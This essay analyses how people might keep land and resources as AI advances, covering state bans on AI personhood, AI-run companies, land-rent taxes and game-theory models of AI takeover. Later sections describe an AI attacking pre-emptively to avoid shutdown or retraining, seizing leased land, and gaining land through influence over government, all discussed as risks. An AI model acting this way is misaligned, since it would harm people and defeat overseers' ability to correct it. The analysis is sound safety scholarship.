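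The pressure of debt may be the part of these cases that applies most to AI. Huddleston can refuse because she doesn't need the money. Many of the Māori who sold owed more than they could repay and had little else to sell, and each of them could open a whole tribe's land to buyers. If AI pushed wages below the cost of living, many more landowners would be in their position, and a refusal that depended on all of them would fail if the one with the largest debts sold.

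## Could laws keep land and resources in human hands?

In the valley with 100 owners, each owner gains 19.5 a year by selling to the AI buyer, whatever her neighbours do. A law against such sales binds all 100 owners at once and removes that temptation. If the courts treat a sale as void, the buyer gets no title, so an owner who is willing to sell has nothing to offer. Raising the price doesn't help the buyer, whereas a high enough price could outweigh a fixed penalty.

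A law also doesn't need everyone's consent. A bare majority can pass a ban, whereas one indebted owner could block the owners' pledge by refusing to sign. Tenants can vote too, even though they have no land to withhold. When sales to AI buyers only raise rents, landowners have no reason to refuse, so a law may be the only way for tenants to prevent the sales.

Laws can restrict who holds title to land, redirect the income from it, or limit how anyone uses it. Several US states have started by restricting who can hold title.

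### Bans on AI personhood and ownership

To own land, a buyer needs legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies hold property, sign contracts and go to court. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to deny it to AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood".

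Utah followed with the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, plants, weather and several other things. The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) cover the rights of companies as well as individuals, so Utah can't give an AI system the narrower rights of a company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

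The sponsors had concerns other than land prices. When Kalantry (2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*) asked Idaho's Tammy Nichols for her reasons, she said AI personhood could undermine natural rights and cause confusion in courts and contracts. Nichols had also warned her colleagues about trees that own themselves, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

At least nine states have introduced or enacted laws of this kind, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That count includes North Dakota, where, according to Liebman, legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee enacted a definition of "person" in April 2026 that excludes AI, software and machines, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House approved a ban 94 to 2,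 but it apparently didn't become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system would not be considered "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to" property of any kind, including land. Anything associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. Representative Thad Claggett introduced it in September 2025. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote.

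Missouri's legislators considered two kinds of ban in 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* repeats Utah's list almost word for word. Several other bills contained an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which resembles Ohio's bill. One of them, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859*, would have stopped AI from owning property or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). According to the summary in LegiList's *SB 1474* (2026), AI systems would not be "recognized as legal entities capable of owning title to property", and their assets would belong to people or organisations instead.

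A Missouri House committee voted 9 to 0 in March for one version of a bill to ban AI systems from owning property, according to LegiScan's *MO HB1746* (2026). Another version reached a House committee in May, where the technology trade group NetChoice opposed it. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), an unofficial tracker, lists only one AI provision that passed that year, a ban on advertising AI as a therapist, so Missouri appears to have no ban on AI systems owning property.

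### Companies, trusts and human stand-ins

None of these laws would stop today's AI buyers, because those buyers are companies. Idaho's law expressly leaves companies' personhood intact. Ohio's bill counts a company as a "person", so if an AI system chose a farm, negotiated the price and ran the machines on it, the company operating the system would own the farm. The developer in Mason County could buy the same land under any of these laws.

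A ban on AI systems owning land and resources would help if it held, because people would then keep all the rent. This is Korinek's first exception, in which AI systems have no property rights. But the rent could go to a handful of shareholders.

An AI system seeking land for its own purposes could also have a person hold the title. A human trustee could own a field and manage it as the system instructed, or a company director could sign whatever it recommended. A court would struggle to distinguish that director from one who takes good advice. Judges could read Ohio's ban on AI "controlling" property broadly enough to cover both cases, but the ban could then also apply to a farmer whose software decides when to water the crops.

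The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could be left with no human members. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. The founder writes a rule that the company must do whatever an AI system decides, gives the company money and then resigns as its only member. If state law lets the company continue, it is still a legal person and can buy land, but no member remains to overrule the AI system or collect the profits.

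*Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) confirms that some states allow an LLC to exist without members, for example after they have all died. Legislators probably weren't thinking of AI when they wrote those rules. One permissive state could be enough, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that AI probably couldn't start an LLC because the process requires "human touches", Government Technology reported. That requirement wouldn't prevent Bayern's example, in which a human founds the company and then leaves. A better safeguard is a law that dissolves any company that has no members for more than a few months, as long as founders can't opt out of it in the company's own rules.

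Patibanda-Sanchez now wants Delaware to create a new type of company run by an AI agent. The company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. It would need no directors or employees, but it would need one member to provide its capital. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) notes that this member could be another company. The state would test the idea in a supervised programme for 30 months, and legislators are due to consider the draft in January 2027.

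In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who now runs a company that builds legal rules into AI systems, argue that bans on AI-run businesses are unlikely to work. They think a recognised legal form would make the agent's conduct traceable and give victims someone to sue. Critics quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative* worry about who would pay for any harm, since the member would usually not be liable for the company's debts. The proposal is less drastic for land ownership than Bayern's example, because the company would still have a member.

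Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, fear that companies made up only of machines would gradually lead to AI rights that disempower people. They recommend that the law require a human to control every AI system. That would rule out Bayern's memberless company, though a human who only signed papers might still formally meet the requirement.

A state that wanted to stop AI buyers altogether would have to restrict companies. North Dakota has limited corporate ownership of farmland since 1932, with exceptions for family businesses. Such a rule doesn't require a court to work out whether a human or a machine decided to buy.

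### Korinek's three options

Korinek's 2018 slides list three policies to counter the danger from scarce resources. Governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, reserve some property for humans under restricted title, or steer technological progress. Korinek describes each in only one line, but his model can show what they would achieve.

Land rent could fund a subsistence income. In the earlier example, a person needs 0.4 a year to live, and machines raise total rent to 2.5. Shared equally, that rent could support 6.25 people who do no work, which was the whole population before the machines arrived.

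A government wouldn't have to take all the rent. In the table, the population stays at 6.25 and a tenth of the people own all the land. The other nine-tenths work, and a tax on rent tops up their wages to 0.4.

| Machine productivity | Total rent | Human wage | People the rent could support without work | Share of rent needed for the landless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 0.1 | 6.25 | 68% |
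| Doubled | 5 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 39% |
| Four times | 10 | 0.025 | 25 | 21% |
| Eight times | 20 | 0.0125 | 50 | 11% |

The tax burden is heaviest at first and eases as machines improve, because rent grows while the cost of keeping people alive stays the same. Korinek adds that technology may reduce the income people need.

Today's resource rents are too low to fund a guaranteed income. Trammell and Patel estimated that rents from natural resources other than urban land make up about 5% of world income. World income is roughly $115 trillion a year, so an equal share of those rents would be about $700 per person, or $2 a day. If wages fell before rents rose, other taxes would have to fund the guaranteed income.

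Korinek's second option, a "human reservation", would give people property rights that they couldn't freely sell. The law could restrict who uses the land or only who owns it. If people got half the land in the example and machines were barred from working there, human labour on that land could support about 3.1 people. Leasing the same half to AI buyers could also support about 3.1 people, without their having to work. Once machines were twice as productive, the rent could support 6.25 people, while farming the land without machines would still support only 3.1. Restricting use therefore means giving up more rent as machines improve, but it guarantees that people can grow food even if AI buyers stop paying.

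Restricting only who can hold title costs less than a broader restriction, but owners can get around it with long leases. At an interest rate of 5%, the first 99 years of rent account for more than 99% of a plot's value, so an owner who leases it for 99 years and is paid in full upfront has practically sold it. A 20-year lease paid in advance hands over 62% of the value. A law would have to limit both the length of leases and payment in advance. The restriction would also have to last, unlike the 25-year trust on plots allotted to Native Americans.

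This protection would have drawbacks for owners. They couldn't use the land as security for a loan, since a lender couldn't take it if they failed to repay, and a family that wanted to move couldn't sell its plot to pay for a new home. But if somebody's wage no longer covered her living costs, being unable to borrow against her land might keep her from losing it.

The third option, steering technology, could mean favouring inventions that make people more productive relative to machines, which raises the wage in Korinek's formula. A harsher form is a ban, such as the one proposed in Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill, which would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

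Even a complete ban on machines wouldn't save the landless in the example. It would raise the wage of the 6.25 people from 0.1 to 0.2, only half of what each needs, and their combined income from wages and rent would fall from 3.125 to 2.5. People today are much further above subsistence, so a ban could preserve good wages for many of them, but the income they gave up would grow as machines improved.

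### Taxing rent and leasing public land

Economists have long admired taxes on land rent because they don't reduce the amount of land. On the wheat farm, a tenant with machines can pay up to 95 tonnes a year. If the government takes half the rent, the landlord keeps 47.5 tonnes but can't charge the tenant more, because no tenant could pay more than 95. The farm still uses six machines and harvests 107 tonnes.

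A tax on machines works less well than a tax on rent, which could raise the same money without leaving land underused. If the government charges 4 tonnes a year for each machine, a machine costs the farmer 6 tonnes instead of 2, so he uses only four. The harvest falls to 100 tonnes. Upkeep takes 8 of those, leaving people 92 tonnes to share instead of 95.

A rent tax also works no matter who holds the title. If an AI company bought the farm, or an AI system bought it through a stand-in, the owner would still owe 47.5 tonnes. This makes the tax much harder to avoid than a ban on AI ownership, because the government only needs to find the land, not work out whether an AI system is behind the owner.

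However, a rent tax wouldn't apply to the fees that a company with a monopoly on machines could charge for hiring them out. The higher those fees were, the less rent there would be to tax. The government would then need to tax the company's profits or break up its monopoly.

Present owners also have good reason to fight the tax. A plot that earns 100 a year is worth 2,000 at 5% interest, and a permanent tax of half the rent cuts that to 1,000 on the day buyers learn of it. The whole loss falls on whoever owns the plot that day, even a family that has just paid full price, because later buyers pay the lower price. A government could reduce this unfairness by taxing only future increases in rent, which would leave today's land values mostly unchanged and still capture most of the gain if AI raised rents sharply.

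Public ownership achieves something similar without a tax. The government keeps the title, leases land to the highest bidder and uses or distributes the rent. Hong Kong's government owns nearly all the land there and leases it to private users. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. Neither arrangement depends on humans doing the work.

Lease terms would matter a great deal. Suppose a government leases a plot for 50 years at a fixed 100 a year, and market rents grow by 5% a year. By the end, the plot could earn about 1,150 a year, and the tenant would keep more than nine-tenths of that. Adjusting the rent every few years would avoid this. Public ownership also gives officials control of all the land, and they can sell it, as the city of Taylor sold its park. A constitutional ban on sales would be harder to undo than an ordinary law.

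### Limits on what AI may use

Governments can also limit how much land or power AI uses, whoever owns them. In the bread example, suppose the law capped the number of AI systems tightly enough to raise the price of an hour of AI work from 1 loaf to 2.5, the lowest price at which the baker could live on her wage. Her wage would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 loaf an hour, and ten hours' work would just feed her. Restricting who owns land or resources could not do this, because the owners could still run as many machines as they liked.

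The cap would create a new kind of rent. An AI system would still cost 1 loaf an hour to run, so whoever held a permit for one would collect the other 1.5. If the government gave the permits to existing AI companies, their shareholders would get this money. If it auctioned them, it could share the proceeds with everyone.

The limits under discussion in 2026 are much cruder. Sanders has proposed a curb on data centres, which Noah Smith thinks may go too far. It would be federal, so developers couldn't avoid it by choosing another state. They can avoid a local ban by building in another county. Woodford County in Kentucky has permanently banned data centres, which has kept the noise and the buildings away from its residents, but Mason County in the same state has approved zoning for one.

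Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, restricting access to electricity rather than land. Such a pause binds only developers who need the grid, so a developer that builds its own gas plant might still be able to go ahead. Exemptions can also let developers avoid a limit. If it covers only sites above a certain size, a developer can split a large project into several small ones. A pause also reduces AI's eventual power use less than a cap would, since delayed projects can still connect later.

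### When AI investment can move

States and countries face the same dilemma as individual sellers when a project brings money to its host but much of the harm falls elsewhere. A country that refuses a data centre loses the tax revenue, and if the company builds it next door instead, AI production expands just as fast and the country still bears its share of the harm. Local harms such as noise or a strained river don't create this dilemma, because a country that refuses the project avoids them whatever its neighbours do.

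Officials and business groups already argue about AI laws in terms of attracting business. KBIA reports that the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told senators the state's bill on AI ownership would deter companies from investing there. The investor Mark Cuban urged governors to let AI agents set up companies because "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. The director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea, given how many companies incorporate there.

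Competition between states especially weakens laws about company form. A company can incorporate in another state by filing some papers, whereas a data centre takes years to build and needs power lines. If Delaware allowed AI-run companies, Ohio's ban on AI managers might have little effect even inside Ohio, because Ohio's courts would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may run a Delaware company.

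A state has more power over the land itself, which can't move. Within limits, it can decide who may own its farms, no matter where the buyer is registered. Federal courts struck down South Dakota's and Nebraska's restrictions on corporate farming because they discriminated against out-of-state interests. A ban aimed at AI companies would therefore probably have to treat local and outside companies alike.

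A tax on land rent holds up best when countries compete with each other. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have a wheat farm that a tenant would rent for 95 tonnes of wheat a year, and one country taxes half of the rent. The tenant pays 95 tonnes in either country and has no reason to move. A buyer would pay about half as much for the taxed farm but owe the tax every year, so the total cost would be about the same. One country can therefore introduce this tax without waiting for others. If it taxed machines instead, they would cost more to use there, and owners would move some of them abroad.

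A national law can end competition between states but not between countries. In the United States, federal officials have pushed both for and against AI regulation. President Trump launched a task force in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws. But James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has demanded safety assessments of Delaware's plan and warned of possible federal legislation, according to TechRadar.

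Countries could agree on common limits by treaty, but each would gain by admitting the projects that the others turned away. In 2026, a company that one country refuses can usually find another site because so much empty desert is available. But if AI production ever covered the best sites elsewhere, a country with land to spare could demand a high rent or strict conditions, because the company would have few alternatives on Earth.

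## Would more capable AI systems respect a refusal?

A deed, a covenant or a ban on AI ownership protects an owner only if somebody enforces it. Ida Huddleston can refuse to sell her Kentucky farm because a sheriff would remove a developer who started digging, and a court would back the sheriff. People do this enforcement work today. If AI systems came to do most of it, along with most farming, manufacturing and military work, she could keep her farm only if those systems, or whoever controlled them, had a reason to respect her refusal.

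### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein look for a reason to respect a refusal in a game-theory model of humanity and an AI system whose goals differ from ours. The system is too strong for people to control reliably, but not strong enough to defeat them without risk. Under today's law, it has no rights and is someone's property.

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so people attack the AI system if they shut it down or retrain it to pursue different goals. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

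| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one among the valley's landowners, and each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

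Salib and Goldstein think a company's ordinary business decisions would start the fight. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone shares the risk, because the government would help the company if the system resisted. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and to attack everyone who might intervene.

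Threatening the system with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but only for some payoffs. People could still make the system work for them, and it would obey if that left it with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would prefer this to leaving it alone only if they got more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. In the table, a one-sided attack yields 5,000, which could be split with 1,500 for the system and 3,500 for people. If it yielded only 3,999, no split would work.

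### How trade could make peace pay

The two sides can't solve this with a contract not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won a war. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary small contracts instead. For example, a company might give the AI system computing time in return for a vaccine, and a court could enforce that deal. The system would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it.

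In the paper's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it would gain from a surprise attack. An attack would end the series, so both sides do better by continuing to trade.

The example leaves out impatience. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 5,000 now is worth as much as 250 a year forever. An AI system that discounts at this rate therefore does better to attack if it gains less than 250 a year from trading with people, however long the trade could last. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed.

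Even very valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI system. It should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will trade too is more than 1 in 2. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of just over 1 in 6 is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

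Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in either case could do all the other's work more cheaply.

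The proposal could also backfire if an AI system used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. People would then face a worse war than the one they had postponed. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They argue that such rules are easier to enforce when AI systems own property, because the systems can then be fined.

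### How much could people refuse to sell?

If people refused to trade anything, an AI system that attacked them would lose only what it lost in the war itself. But selling everything would be no safer, because people would then have nothing left to withhold from an AI system that didn't need their work.

In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects to get 40% from fighting, and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. People could keep up to 60% before the AI system did better by going to war. The other rows below apply the same calculation to stronger AI systems.

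| Chance that AI wins | Share of resources the war destroys | What AI can expect from war | Most that people can keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The calculation leaves out the gains from trade, which would let people keep more. People would also keep more if the AI system were cautious, since it might not want to risk its existence on a 90% chance of winning. But at these odds, if people refused to give up more than a small share of the land, the AI system would need a reason other than fear of war to respect their refusal.

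Leasing looks like a sensible compromise because the owner can withhold the land again when the lease ends, but whether the tenant respects the lease may depend on the rent. On the wheat farm, competition pushed the rent up to 95 tonnes a year and left the machines with only their upkeep. An AI tenant in that position would risk only its upkeep by seizing the farm, and could gain 95 tonnes a year. To give the tenant more to lose, owners would have to charge less than the competitive rent.

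People could also make war a worse option for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest a way of shutting them down that would work only some of the time but would still reduce their chance of winning. Another idea is a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing these chips would hurt humans too, but it would hurt AI much more. The mechanism could go off by accident, though, and it would be less of a threat to an AI that had stockpiled chips.

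### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Guive Assadi thinks human property could be safe even if people did no useful work and lived entirely on rent. He asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, not counting federal property. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would worry about having their own property seized next. People who might soon lose their property have little reason to work or invest.

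Assadi wants to give AI systems property rights because he expects that systems with their own property would have the same worry if some of them seized human land.

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took crops from peasants. He said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

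Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that AI systems could take property only from those who produced nothing, so a system that still did useful work would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that newer systems would eventually replace that system too, and it would want to keep its savings. Filan suggested that AI systems might be easier to upgrade than people. Assadi asked why people couldn't also be upgraded, for example as digital copies. His first answer is therefore strongest if AI keeps improving and older systems can't keep up.

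Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI system becomes far stronger than all others, since it would have nobody to fear. This could happen if AI rapidly improved its own software without needing more chips, which he gives a 5–10% chance. Instead, he expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, working alongside people for years and owning property under the same laws.

The history of colonial land is harder for him to explain. He says expelling the Cherokee hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them got worse. But American settlers didn't conclude that their own farms were next. In New Zealand, settlers' titles stayed secure while the government confiscated Māori land. Settlers could easily see that they weren't the target, and AI systems might see the same if a law took land only from humans.

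Assadi argues that total seizure is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one, as in Tasmania. He thinks the line between humans and AI would be less clear if both worked in the same organisations. Joint ownership would probably also help, because if people and AI systems held shares in the same companies and lent each other money, a government couldn't void the human claims without disrupting many of the AI systems' claims.

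### A city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they argue that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Similarly, a farmer can take eggs from his hen without his neighbours thinking he's a thief and locking their doors.

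Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The human residents must use it for the mice's benefit and obey the mice's decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how or when this arrangement would end, but they expect humans would soon hold nearly all the power. They think human ownership of a world run by much smarter AI systems would be just as unstable.

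AI systems might also be able to trust one another in ways that people can't, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building another AI system to enforce their agreements. People couldn't tell whether that system would cheat them, so they would be poor partners in any deal that depended on it.

This is also a problem for anyone who gives up land in return for a promise. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a used-car salesman who asks $8,000 for a car worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A clever salesman who sees that she can't tell whether a car works will offer her a broken one. A landowner who trades her farm to an AI system for a lifelong income has the same problem. If no court has power over the AI system, she can't make it keep paying once it has the farm.

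One weakness of the comparison with mice is that people and AI systems can talk to each other, whereas mice can't bargain, sue or explain what they want. Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace's argument that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, if we could ask them to. But communication only makes a deal possible, and AI systems would still need some other reason to respect the land of people who had no useful work to offer.

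The more important disagreement is about how well AI systems could coordinate. Assadi doubts that they could read each other's minds reliably, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. He also argues that anyone who helped build a joint enforcer could hide a back door in it. If he is right, AI systems would still have to judge each other by past behaviour, and robbing humans would look bad. But this protection would weaken as AI systems got better at checking each other's intentions, so relying on it for centuries would be risky.

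### Losing land without a fight

An AI buyer with enough influence over a government could use taxes to gain the use of land without seizing it. Suppose a family owns a field that would rent for 10 a year as farmland or 100 as a site for solar panels. The government taxes land at a fifth of the highest rent it could earn, so the family owes 20 a year. This is more than the field earns as a farm, but the family can lease it out for solar panels at 100 and keep the title.

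Then the county rezones the area for power generation and bans farming there. The government also limits power generation licences to companies that own their sites. The family can no longer farm the field or lease it for solar panels, but it still owes 20 a year. It has to sell unless it has other income. If only one company has a licence, that company can more or less set the price, as the colonial government did when it kept other buyers away from Māori land.

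A legislature could pass each of these rules in the normal way, and a court might uphold them all. Other owners' fear of being next would also protect the family less than it would against outright seizure. AI companies that owned their sites and had licences could easily pay the tax, so they could support the rules without worrying about their own property.

The bans on AI personhood in states such as Utah wouldn't prevent AI from influencing government, because AI companies could still lobby and officials could still follow AI advice. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. They worry that if AI systems can't vote, a human government might tax them until their property rights meant little. But they note that few governments do this to immigrants or foreign companies, even when they can't vote, because it would destroy the benefits of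 trading with them.

If AI systems dominated politics, human landowners could not count on the restraint that governments show foreign companies, which can take their business elsewhere. A family can't move its field, and if it has to sell, the government loses no tax revenue because the new owner owes the same tax.

### When the state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. Machines would become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including work, decision-making and companionship. People would lose some influence each time a machine replaced them, until they had little left.

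David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, thinks democracy spread because countries competed with each other, not because rulers became more moral. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If machines can do the fighting and the producing, governments lose this reason to treat people well.

Automation could shift bargaining power from workers to AI companies. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on people's work and 20 from companies. A general strike could cost it most of its income. After automation, it collects 95 from AI companies and 5 from workers. It could then ignore a strike, but would find it hard to ignore a threat by the AI companies to leave. If those companies wanted the family's field rezoned, the government would have good reason to agree.

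*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with countries that depend on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments earn most of their money without their citizens' work and, according to the paper, have lost the incentive to look after them. But the paper claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services. Oil states are therefore better evidence that a government with its own income can deny its citizens a say in how they are governed than that it will let them starve.

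The paper recommends passing taxes on AI before governments stop caring what citizens want. This makes sense if early laws are hard to repeal, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could change the tax or stop sharing the money.

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that people could own shares in the whole economy through index funds, and that governments could tax AI to support everyone else. This would help people whose wages had collapsed, but their shares would be only as secure as the courts that enforce ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts one of its central worries, which is that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, in order to last, and that AI would remove this constraint.

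A more serious objection is that people might have AI systems of their own. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that AI systems that reliably accept human correction would solve much of the problem. The commenter suspects Kulveit and colleagues would disagree, even if everyone had such a system to represent them and kept control of their property and power.

With a system like this, the family could learn of the rezoning plan early, work out its likely effects and organise the neighbours to vote against it. That could be enough while elections still decide who governs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But elections depend on officials, police and soldiers accepting the result. If AI systems did those jobs, the family's own AI could advise it on how to vote but couldn't make the government's AI systems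 obey the winner.
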